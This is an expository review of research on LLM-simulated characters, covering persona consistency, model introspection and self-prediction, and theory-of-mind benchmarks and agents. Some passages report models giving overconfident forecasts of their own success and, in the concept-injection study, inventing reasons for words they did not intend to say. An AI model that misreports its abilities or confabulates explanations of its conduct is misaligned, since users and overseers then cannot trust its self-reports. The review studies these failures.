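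The characters live in a desert, on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and all run on Claude Haiku 4.5. They include a medic who will not refuse aid to the dying and a poisoner whose one rule is never to kill a child. A central siphon restores about 37 units of water per tick (one turn of the simulation). Each character loses one, two or three units per tick, depending on the experimental condition, and dies when it has none left.

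In nine pilot runs of up to 300 ticks, the characters added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, a disgraced negotiator, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy". Drusa, a cult leader, resolved not to hide her will to power behind spiritual language. The most extended case is Hale, a water-trader whose profile describes him as "constitutionally allergic to charity". In one run he revised his profile five times, concluding that he was capable of self-deception and that he had been reorganising himself without changing his conduct. He completed no trades in that run, and in six of the others he died before he could reflect.

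Ng and colleagues don't interpret this as characters coming to know themselves, and the study's design gives good reasons for caution. The reflection prompt shows the model the old and new profiles side by side and asks whether the character has changed, which invites a story of moral growth. Training as a helpful assistant may also encourage such stories. The researchers have not yet run a condition without personas to show how much of this language the model produces anyway. They also found the self-deception theme after looking at the data, and no independent coder has checked it.

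Raw counts can mislead too. In one run with the lowest water cost, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries. After Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by subject, the net gain in boundaries that protect other people was one.

A second study varied the threshold for reflection, which is a total of importance ratings, as in Smallville. Each run lasted 40 ticks.

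| Threshold | Characters that revised their profile (of 25) | Mean tick of first revision | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

A lower threshold gives more chances to revise, so this pattern is expected from the mechanism alone. It still matters to anyone running a simulation, because the threshold looks like a technical detail but partly determines how much the characters appear to change. Ng and colleagues also report that the ruthless characters' revisions went in the same direction at thresholds of 40 and 80. This is weak evidence, because the comparison rests on two added boundaries in each run and the whole sweep contains only eight revisions.

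One of the project's questions was whether hardship weakens a character's principles, and it remains open. In the runs that Ng and colleagues compared directly, nine characters changed their profiles at the lowest water cost and four at each of the higher ones. But no character survived to the end at the higher costs, and characters can't revise their profiles after they die. An edited profile also doesn't show that a character behaves differently. Comparing the profiles with the action log could settle that, because the simulation lets characters break their own boundaries, but Ng and colleagues leave this to later work.

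### Training a character to stay the same

Change of this kind is usually a fault in simulated patients and students. A model playing someone with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words from a therapist, and a simulated student may drop a stated learning style as soon as the teacher prefers another. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) defines three ways to score this inconsistency. In each, a second language model, J, acts as judge and returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they are not.

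Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the character's T lines, r₁ to r_T, with the persona prompt P:

C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with everything the character said before it, and takes the worst result:

C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), with the sum over t from 2 to T and the minimum over all i < t

Taking the minimum makes this measure strict, since a line that contradicts any one earlier line scores zero. For the last measure, Q&A consistency, the judge answers a set of questions about the character twice, once from the persona and once from the conversation so far. The score is the share of answers that agree. This can detect when a socially anxious patient has started to sound keen on crowds, even if no line directly contradicts the persona.

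Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with reinforcement learning, using the prompt-to-line score as the reward after each turn. The table gives the untrained model's scores and the gain from training.

| Role | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A | Prompt-to-line gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.824 | 0.800 | 0.867 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 | 37.6% |
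| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 | 58.5% |

The gains must be relative, because a score of 0.619 can't rise by 58.5 points on a scale that ends at 1. Before training, the chat partner's lines almost never contradicted one another, but more than a third of them didn't fit the persona in the prompt. A researcher who read the transcript without seeing the persona would have found a coherent character and noticed nothing wrong.

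The reliability of these scores depends on the judge. Thirty human annotators rated samples of dialogue. According to the paper's tables, the judge agreed with them about 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. The paper's text gives lower figures of 77% and 69%, but the judge's agreement rate is still the higher one. The judge did worst on Q&A consistency in casual conversation, where it matched the annotators only half the time. The evidence of improvement is also somewhat circular, because the same score was used to reward the models and to measure their gains. Abdulhai and colleagues had people rate ten dialogues from the trained models, and they report that these ratings support the gains.

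They also acknowledge a deeper limit. People change their minds, and a patient whose therapy is working should sound different by the end. A model trained on this reward would lose points for portraying that recovery, or for writing Seraveth's new boundary if it departed from her original profile. Consistency with a fixed description is useful when the description should stay the same, as in a short tutoring session, but it could be a defect in a simulation of several months.

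### What the model expects its characters to do

A character can match its persona in conversation and still make choices that neither people nor the model playing it predicted. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies et al., 2025) tested this with the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player, with larger amounts showing more trust. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return.

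The researchers tested Gemma 2 27B from Google and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They first asked each model how a personal attribute would affect the outcome, for example how it would rank age groups by trust. They then had the same model play 50 personas, one at a time, and ranked the groups by how much they sent. They compared the two rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

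When the question mentioned only trust in general, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.80 for Gemma, 0.49 for the larger Llama and 0.80 for the smaller one. Explaining the rules of the game first did not help, with medians of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.40. In a third version, the researchers asked how many dollars each group would send, and the median reached 0.83 for Gemma but fell to 0.00 for the smaller Llama. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that this version gives better rankings, but their medians support that only for Gemma. The correlations are also coarse because each attribute has so few groups. US citizenship, for example, has only two, so its ranking is either right or backwards.

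When asked for dollar amounts, the models also greatly exaggerated the size of personality's effects. Their forecasts of how much of the variation in sending depended on openness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, were off by 54 to 56 percentage points. The models predicted that more open people would send more, but openness barely affected how much their characters sent.

Mannekote and colleagues then put a belief into the prompt to see whether the characters would follow it. The belief was either the model's own earlier ranking or an altered version that correlated with the original at 0.80 (a weak change) or 0.20 (a strong one). The table shows how well the characters' behaviour matched the belief in the prompt.

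| Belief in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | under 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Weakly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding the Llama models of what they had said made their characters match their stated beliefs, while Gemma's characters stopped matching its beliefs altogether. Mannekote and colleagues say that altering the beliefs undermines consistency. The figures fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the characters largely ignored the new belief, since unchanged behaviour would also match an altered ranking less well. Either way, a social scientist can't simulate a population in which older people are more generous just by writing so in the prompt.

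The last experiment asked the model to forecast one character's moves over up to six rounds, against a partner who returned the same amount every round ($1, $3 or $5). Because the partner was predictable, nearly all the uncertainty came from the model's own play. For most pairings of model and partner, the error was larger for rounds further ahead. The exception was the smaller Llama, whose error stayed flat or fell slightly against the two more generous partners. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may do better, but did not test any.

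### Whether a model can predict itself better than an outsider can

An agent's correct prediction of its own behavior is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Someone who has watched Paul order coffee every morning for a year can predict what he will order tomorrow. Similarly, a language model may predict its own answers correctly because it has learned from its training text how language models tend to answer. Self-knowledge would give the agent an advantage in predicting its own behavior that no observer could have, however much they had seen.

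In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) test that idea. They first record how a model, M1, behaves on a large set of prompts. Then they train M1 to answer hypothetical questions about this behaviour, such as whether its reply to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They train a second, stronger model, M2, on the same questions and answers. Finally, both models predict what M1 would do on prompts that neither saw in training.

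If M1 predicted its own behavior only from the record, M2 should predict it at least as well, because M2 has the same record and is more capable. Binder and colleagues found that M1 did better, and they argue that it must therefore be using internal information that the record does not contain. They call this privileged access.

A second experiment tested whether M1 had simply memorised its old habits. The researchers trained M1 further so that its behaviour changed, without giving it any facts about the new behaviour. When they asked it about itself again, its predictions followed the new behaviour, not the old. If M1 had been relying on a memorised description, its predictions would still have followed the old behaviour.

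M1 may only be running the same computation twice, once to act and once to answer a question about acting. That would still give it a way to learn facts about itself that an outsider lacks, much as people imagine a situation to find out how they would react. But it would not show that the model can report on the states that produce its behaviour. Binder and colleagues also found the effect only on simple tasks, and not on more complex ones such as predicting something about a long piece of writing.

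Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, obtained a negative result with a stricter comparison. They tested grammar, where a researcher can measure what a model knows without asking it. If a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, that counts as a judgment that the sentence is grammatical. The researchers then prompted 21 open models with questions about such sentences. If a model has access to its own knowledge, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit the probabilities of another model with nearly the same knowledge.

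The models answered the grammar questions well, but their answers showed no such special fit. This matters for the earlier result because M1 and M2 were quite different models, so some of M1's advantage could have come from its similarity to the model it was predicting, which a close relative of M1 would share. The two studies don't strictly conflict, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues tested models without that training. Together they suggest that training can bring out some self-prediction on simple questions, and that a model's fluent talk about its own knowledge doesn't show that it has access to that knowledge.

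### Planting a thought and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, looks inside the network while the model is reporting, which neither of the previous experiments does. In his method, called concept injection, he first finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept by comparing the network's activity on text that involves the concept with its activity on other text. He then adds that pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought.

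Unlike ordinary questioning, the method gives the experimenter an independent record of what was in the network. Pushing a network towards the concept of the sea will make it talk about the sea, with or without introspection. But in the successful trials the model reported noticing something unusual before it had named the concept, so it could not have inferred that something was unusual by reading its own earlier words.

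The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most favourable strength and location in the network. They seldom claimed to notice a thought when Lindsey had injected nothing. They missed injections that were too weak, and became confused or fixated on the concept when the injection was too strong.

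Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday self-explanation. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he had also injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for it. The model seems to have checked the word against its own earlier activity, so altering that activity could fool it.

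A success rate of one in five shows that such a link can exist, but it is far too low for anyone to rely on a model's reports about itself. Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and depends heavily on context. Injecting a concept is also an unnatural intervention, and detecting it is a different skill from accurately explaining why one chose to send $6 rather than $4.

### Forecasting success

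When an agent has to decide whether to attempt a task, the most useful thing it can estimate about itself is its chance of success. These estimates can be too high or too low on average, and they can fail to separate the tasks the agent will complete from those it won't. Suppose an agent succeeds on five of ten tasks. If it gives itself a 90% chance on every task, it makes both errors. If it gives 95% to the five it will complete and 85% to the others, it is just as overconfident on average, but it ranks every success above every failure, and someone else could correct the numbers.

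*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested was overconfident, though most could rank tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, but the Claude models improved from one generation to the next. In tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, even as evidence of trouble accumulated. Showing models their past failures in the prompt made some more cautious but did not change others.

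These self-prediction results don't settle whether the models have privileged access. An outsider with a list of a model's past successes could also guess that it will do well on short tasks and badly on long ones. To test for privileged access, a researcher would have to repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison with predictions of the model's success.

### Why a good self-description is weak evidence of self-knowledge

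A character may describe itself consistently and accurately without knowing itself. Ines says she is careful with money, gives the same answer from one day to the next, and buys the cheaper coat. In a person, we would take this as evidence of self-knowledge.

The argument depends on where the description came from. A person's habits exist before anyone asks about them, so describing them accurately requires some way of finding them out. Ines's description came before her habits. The program puts the same sentence about being careful with money into the prompt that produces her answers and the prompt that produces her shopping. Her answers match her shopping because both come from that sentence, and she did not have to observe anything.

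Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 people and then answer a personality questionnaire as each of them, rating themselves on 1,710 adjectives. They used the same number of people as a 2004 study that led to HEXACO, a well-known six-part theory of personality. When they looked for six groups of adjectives that tended to go together, as the 2004 study had, the groups for dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness were highly coherent, but the other three had poor coherence.

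The strongest link between an adjective and its group was 0.91 for the characters and 0.66 for the human participants. Mercer and colleagues take this to mean that the characters answered more consistently than people do, and count it as a limitation. All 310 characters also gave identical ratings for seven words, including "homicidal", "lewd" and "illiterate". Except for "illiterate", these are the kind of words that safety training teaches a model to avoid, so the identical ratings probably reflect the underlying model rather than the characters.

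Mercer and colleagues warn that such questionnaires assume a stable identity and a capacity for introspection, neither of which really applies to a language model. They also cite work by Muhua Huang and colleagues on whether personality scores carry over into behavior. Characters with assigned personalities scored much as people do on the questionnaire, and their risk-taking followed the human pattern, but their choices in ethical dilemmas did not.

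A model can also report a character's feelings just by reading about them, as the models did for the invented employees in the benchmark by Vaid and Whillans. Good reading comprehension is enough to produce a plausible rating. When a character rates its own mood from its memory stream, the underlying model is doing the same thing in the first person.

A character's description of itself can therefore be accurate when the model's predictions of its own behaviour are wrong, and vice versa. Suppose Ines's notes about herself match her past behaviour. If a researcher steps outside the story and asks the model that plays her how often Ines would give a stranger more than $5 in 100 runs of the Trust Game, the model may predict 80 when the true figure is 30.

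In the reverse case, Paul's persona makes him certain that he is an excellent driver, but the setting gives him an old car and icy roads. In character, he promises to arrive on time. The underlying model, prompted separately, may correctly predict that he will drive into a ditch in most runs. Paul's account of himself is wrong, but an accurate simulation has to reproduce that error because people overrate themselves.

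For this reason, anyone who interviews an agent should decide beforehand whose knowledge the interview is meant to measure. Mannekote and colleagues propose asking the underlying model what it expects before running a large simulation, to catch unwanted assumptions early. With the models they tested, this check would sometimes have given false reassurance. Unless the researchers first told it about the game, the larger Llama predicted the effect of age on trust in exactly the reverse order from the one its characters then produced.

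## How an agent infers what other agents believe and want

In the made-up kitchen fire, Ines puts a hand on Paul's shoulder because she has worked out that he can neither see the flames nor hear her. This takes theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends, and predict its actions from that. The underlying model needs the same ability to write Paul's next move, because its prompt may describe the fire in detail while Paul knows nothing about it.

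### Working back from an action to a goal

An observer sees what someone does and has to work back to the reason. For a goal g and an action a, Bayes' rule says how:

P(g | a) ∝ P(a | g) × P(g)

P(g), the prior, is how probable the goal seemed before the observer saw the action. P(a | g), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. Multiplying the two, then rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible goals add up to 1, gives the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the action.

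Suppose Paul comes home and Ines thinks he is equally likely to want to cook or to be about to go out again. He opens a kitchen cupboard. She thinks the probability of him doing this is 0.8 if he wants to cook and 0.3 if he is going out, since he might be looking for his keys. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the probability that he wants to cook is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or 0.73. If he then opens another cupboard and the likelihoods are the same, Ines uses 0.73 as the new prior and the probability rises to 0.88. This second update treats the two actions as separate evidence. If Paul always opens every cupboard once he has opened one, Ines learns nothing new from seeing him open the second.

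Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. If Ines moved the pasta while Paul was out, he will look for it in its old place, and his search makes sense only to someone who knows what he has and hasn't seen. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, give a fuller formula for inferring a belief b from the state s and the action a:

P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) · P(b | b′, o) · P(o | s) · P(b′) · P(g)

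Here b′ is the person's earlier belief, o is what the person observed, and the sum runs over every possible earlier belief, observation and goal. From right to left, the terms of the formula follow the order of events. Paul starts with a goal and a belief, sees some part of the kitchen, updates his belief, and acts. He didn't see the pasta being moved, so his belief stays the same and he opens the wrong cupboard.

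The same scheme covers beliefs about beliefs. If Ines wonders where Paul thinks she put the pasta, the state she has beliefs about includes his belief and goal. Psychologists call a belief about the world first-order and a belief about someone else's belief second-order.

### Building the inference into an agent

Before a conversation, a Smallville agent receives a summary of its relationship with the other character, but the model has to guess what that character believes and wants. No step prompts the model to consider what the other character has seen or compares the guess with what that character does next.

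*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) adds that comparison to an agent built on the Smallville design. The agent plays games from Melting Pot, a benchmark of small worlds in which several players compete or cooperate. In one game, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, and the mix each has collected decides who wins when they meet. The agent's prompt contains the rules but not the opponent's strategy.

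The agent's record of past rounds goes in, and GPT-4 writes a hypothesis about the opponent in plain language, such as that it always plays rock. The model then uses each of its best hypotheses to predict the opponent's next move. After the move, the program gives each hypothesis a reward r of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and updates the hypothesis's value V:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

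The agent bases its plans on a hypothesis once the hypothesis's score, V, reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. Until then, the agent plans from its most recent hypothesis. When the model writes a new hypothesis, its prompt includes the best of the old ones so it can refine them.

This rule discounts past evidence faster than Bayes' rule does. Even after a perfect record, when V is close to 1, a single wrong prediction lowers V to about 0.4 and the agent drops the hypothesis. That helps against an opponent that changes strategy halfway through, but against one that plays rock four times out of five, the agent would keep dropping a hypothesis that is mostly right.

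The agent beat every comparison system in all nine versions of the two-player game, including one against an opponent that always plays the best reply to the agent's last move. In a version with eight players, it came first in six of eight scenarios. It also did well in a cooking game, especially with a capable partner. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, it sometimes punished a partner that began by defecting, then cooperated again once the partner did. But OPRE, a reinforcement-learning method, scored higher in that game overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, since their own agent often crossed the map for resources that had been close by. Each result comes from only five episodes.

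Tests with parts of the system removed showed that GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis by reasoning alone, but needed to score its hypotheses to do so reliably. The method works when an opponent's strategy can be stated in a sentence and every round gives a clear result to check it against. Conversations between flatmates rarely meet either condition. People also had to write the prompts and the rules of each game by hand.

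*AutoToM* applies the Bayesian formula to written stories. A story and a question go in, and a language model lists the states, actions and utterances in order. It proposes the fewest mental variables that could answer the question, suggests a few possible values for each, and estimates every conditional probability in the formula. The program does the multiplying and adding. It then scores the result:

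U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two possible answers are equally likely. The second term penalizes complexity. If U is too low, the program adds another variable or looks one step further back in the story.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she begins arranging them in a bouquet. When the model includes only the state, her observation and her belief, the program assigns a probability of 0.50 both to her having noticed the damage and to her not having noticed it. The penalty for complexity is 0.04, so U is −0.733, which is below the threshold. The program then adds her action and her goal to the model, so that her using the roses counts as evidence that she thinks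 they are fresh.

In the first reported results, *AutoToM* using GPT-4o averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. The gain was largest on MMToM-QA, which has long accounts of someone searching a house for an object (75.5% against 44.0%), and small on BigToM, a set of short stories like Kavya's (86.9% against 82.4%). A system designed for one kind of story still did better than *AutoToM* on that kind, at 98.6% against 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar, or overlooks a variable that matters. The score U doesn't reveal all of these mistakes, because it is higher for confident answers whether or not they are right.

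*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser version of the same idea, called thought-tracing, to follow one character through a text. The model first notes whether the character perceived each event. It then writes four hypotheses about what the character is thinking and carries them forward as the story goes on. Whenever the character acts, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the program turns the ratings into weights. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of four in proportion to the weights. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them, which probably varies the wording more than the ideas. The output is the story with a summary of the character's thoughts after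 each event.

GPT-4o's score on a reworded set of classic belief stories rose from 59.5% to 76.0% when it could read the output of thought-tracing. Kim and colleagues write that thought-tracing improved every model on every benchmark, but in their table Llama 3.3's score on MMToM-QA fell from 47.0% to 44.0% unless the model also reasoned step by step.

The most useful finding for anyone building a simulated person is that most of the method's benefit came from writing down what the character had perceived. Removing those notes lowered GPT-4o's score on the belief stories by 16.2 points, nearly all of what it had gained, while removing the weighting of hypotheses, the step that resembles Bayes' rule, lowered it by only 4.2.

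The method also has a characteristic error. When a character keeps coming across the same object during a search and leaves it alone, the models tend to infer that the character wants it, apparently because it is mentioned often. Bayes' rule gives the opposite answer. If Paul has just seen the kettle, the probability that he keeps searching might be 0.1 if he wants it and 0.9 if he wants something else. Starting from even odds, seeing him continue the search lowers the probability that he wants the kettle to 0.1.

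### False-belief stories and the alterations that broke them

The psychologists Wimmer and Perner published the standard test of theory of mind in children in 1983. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child who names the new place has not distinguished what that person believes from what is true.

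Michal Kosinski tested language models on forty new tasks of this kind, which an assistant wrote by hand so that the models could not have memorised them. Later accounts of his results differ. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) gives a score of 93% for the older GPT-3.5 and compares it to a nine-year-old. An older model is unlikely to have outperformed its successor on the same test, so the figures probably come from different versions of Kosinski's work, which circulated from 2023 and was published in 2024. The survey also cites a separate study in which GPT-4 and two other models did better than children aged seven to ten on first-order tasks, with lower accuracy on second-order ones.

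Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 how little such scores could mean. In one familiar story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, which had solved the original, still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. The model had apparently learned what usually happens in stories about mislabelled bags. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports many similar examples.

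Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in models newer than GPT-3.5 that reason at length before they answer. In their true-belief stories, the character's belief is correct, which should make the question easier.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o with thought-tracing | 84.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% |
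| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

A model that always answered that the character was mistaken would score 100% on the false-belief stories and 0% on the true-belief stories, and o1-preview and o3-mini come close to that. Allowing o3-mini to reason for longer lowered its true-belief score. Kim and colleagues could not identify the cause because the developers have not released the training data. A perfect score on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence that a model understands other people, since assuming that everyone is misinformed shows no more understanding than assuming that everyone knows everything.

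Critics also pointed out that older tests could have leaked into models' training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a second generation of benchmarks that balance the types of question and keep the stories out of that text. One of them, ToMATO, uses questions about conversations between two language models that have different information.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

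A model simulating people usually has to write what a person with certain beliefs does next, and seldom has to answer a question about those beliefs. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that can answer questions about a person's beliefs can also predict what that person will do.

Gu and colleagues test models on 1,147 stories, each two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to judge whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, predict whether she will pay or report it, and, after reading that she paid, judge whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, on subjects including locked phones, medical products and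 hidden flaws in second-hand goods. Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid.

They tested 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Does the person know? | What will the person do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
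| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is far too low for guessing, so it must have been following a rule that usually gives the wrong answer, most likely judging Mary by what the reader knows instead of what she knows. "Reasonable" is ambiguous, and someone could argue that buying mouldy food is never reasonable, but the question about what Mary will do has no such ambiguity. Gu and colleagues also report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

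Asking a model to think step by step helped only a little, and one transcript shows why. A neighbour sees Emily walking by with a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour's main concern would be safety and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, but its reasoning did not address how the neighbour could know about the snake.

Reminding the model of its own earlier answer, that the person was unaware, worked better. With that answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the person would do and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved on both, but reached only 42.2% on the second. This agrees with the thought-tracing result that models can usually infer what a character knows, and they use it more often when it is written in the prompt. It suggests adding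 a separate step to a simulation that records what each character is aware of before the model writes what anyone does. The program would have to select which facts to ask about, though, which is harder in a town with many events than in a story with one hidden fact.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper whose full title calls theory-of-mind benchmarks broken, define the difference formally. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, and they measure it by the distance between the predicted actions and the real ones. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that behaviour. They measure this by regret, the reward the agent missed over T rounds:

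regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward in round t from the best possible reply to this partner, and rₜ is the reward the agent received.

Open models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player that chose at random would average 0 and have a regret of about 1 per round.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
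|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time, but still played each move about a third of the time. It may have been following textbook advice, since that strategy is the right defence against an opponent who might exploit any pattern. But the strategy makes no sense against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row. The separate prompts for predicting and playing partly explain the mismatch, since nothing forced the model to use its prediction when it chose a move. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers overlook this mismatch because they take it for granted that people use what they know about others when deciding what to do.

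These models were weak even when the paper appeared, and the newer Llama 3 did better. The current version of *SimpleToM* includes a more recent model, GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 was almost perfect at identifying what a person knew, but did worse than the older o1-preview at using that knowledge. So the gap between these two abilities did not close steadily as models improved.

### Games between models

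Many social situations are harder than rock, paper, scissors against a fixed opponent because both sides have to adapt at once. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) studies one such game, the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each pick one of two options. Both would rather match than not, but each prefers a different option. Suppose Ines and Paul want to spend every Friday together, but she prefers the cinema and he prefers football. People who play the game repeatedly often settle on taking turns.

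Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated game in which two players prefer different options but both gain by choosing the same one. Against GPT-3.5, which also tended to insist on its own favourite, GPT-4 mostly repeated its preferred option and only occasionally gave in. It also did badly against a simple program that alternated between the two options, although taking turns would have served both players well. When the researchers changed which option GPT-4 preferred, it repeated the new one instead. A researcher who used GPT-4 to simulate a couple might mistake this habit for a finding about couples.

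Players in a negotiation can promise, threaten and persuade, rather than only choosing from a table of moves and payoffs as in a matrix game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which dozens of participants entered agents to play mixed-motive scenarios, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Scores in such a contest are harder to interpret than scores in rock, paper, scissors, because an agent that fails to reach an agreement may have misread its partner, or may have read the partner correctly and argued badly.

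Tests from 2026 also move away from questions about stories. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether a model can plan and act to make someone else believe something, which requires it to anticipate what that person will conclude from its actions. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses Schelling points, the choices people converge on without communicating because each thinks the other will expect that choice. Both make it harder for a model to succeed by recognising a familiar plot.

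*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes a "knowing-doing gap" between what models predict about others and how those models act. It relies mainly on the 2024 argument about literal and functional theory of mind, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. Some of them may have narrowed the gap, and a researcher who plans to use one in a simulation would benefit from first testing it on the supermarket stories, which are public and take little time to run.

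### When one model speaks for everyone

All these tests assume that each character's knowledge is limited. That limit disappears if a single prompt contains every character's secrets and the model writes the whole conversation at once. Many researchers generate dialogue this way because it takes little compute and the result reads well.

*Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how simulated social interactions change when models can see every character's private information. It used Sotopia, a set of 90 social situations and 40 characters with private goals and secrets. In one situation, a character is selling an antique chair for $100, and the other character's private goal is to buy it for $80. Every situation was run in three modes. In script mode, one model saw everything and wrote the whole scene. In agents mode, the characters took turns, and each had its own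 model and prompt and knew only its own side. Mind-readers mode was the same, except that each character could also see the other's goals and secrets. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral played the characters, with 450 simulations for each model in each mode. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

The characters achieved their goals significantly more often in script mode and mind-readers mode than in agents mode. Human judges also found the scripts more natural, partly because the separate agents talked too much.

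Two tasks show why the scripts succeeded. In one, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and have to find out whether they know anyone in common. In script mode, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% in agents mode. One scripted character asks almost at once whether the other knows Jacob, who is the shared friend. The model could choose his name because it had both lists, but two real strangers could name him that early only by luck. Mind-readers did about as well as the script on this task, so the difference comes from knowing the other person's list.

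In bargaining scenarios, characters scripted by a single model agreed on a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for separate agents. Separate agents that were told each other's goals still scored significantly lower than the scripted characters, so something besides shared information must have contributed to the difference. A model writing both sides may tend to write scenes that end in a deal, while a separate agent can walk away, and often did. The comparison includes no figure for human bargainers, so 30% isn't necessarily the more realistic rate. The gap between the two rates shows that a researcher could get very different answers about how readily people compromise by changing how the program divides up the prompts.

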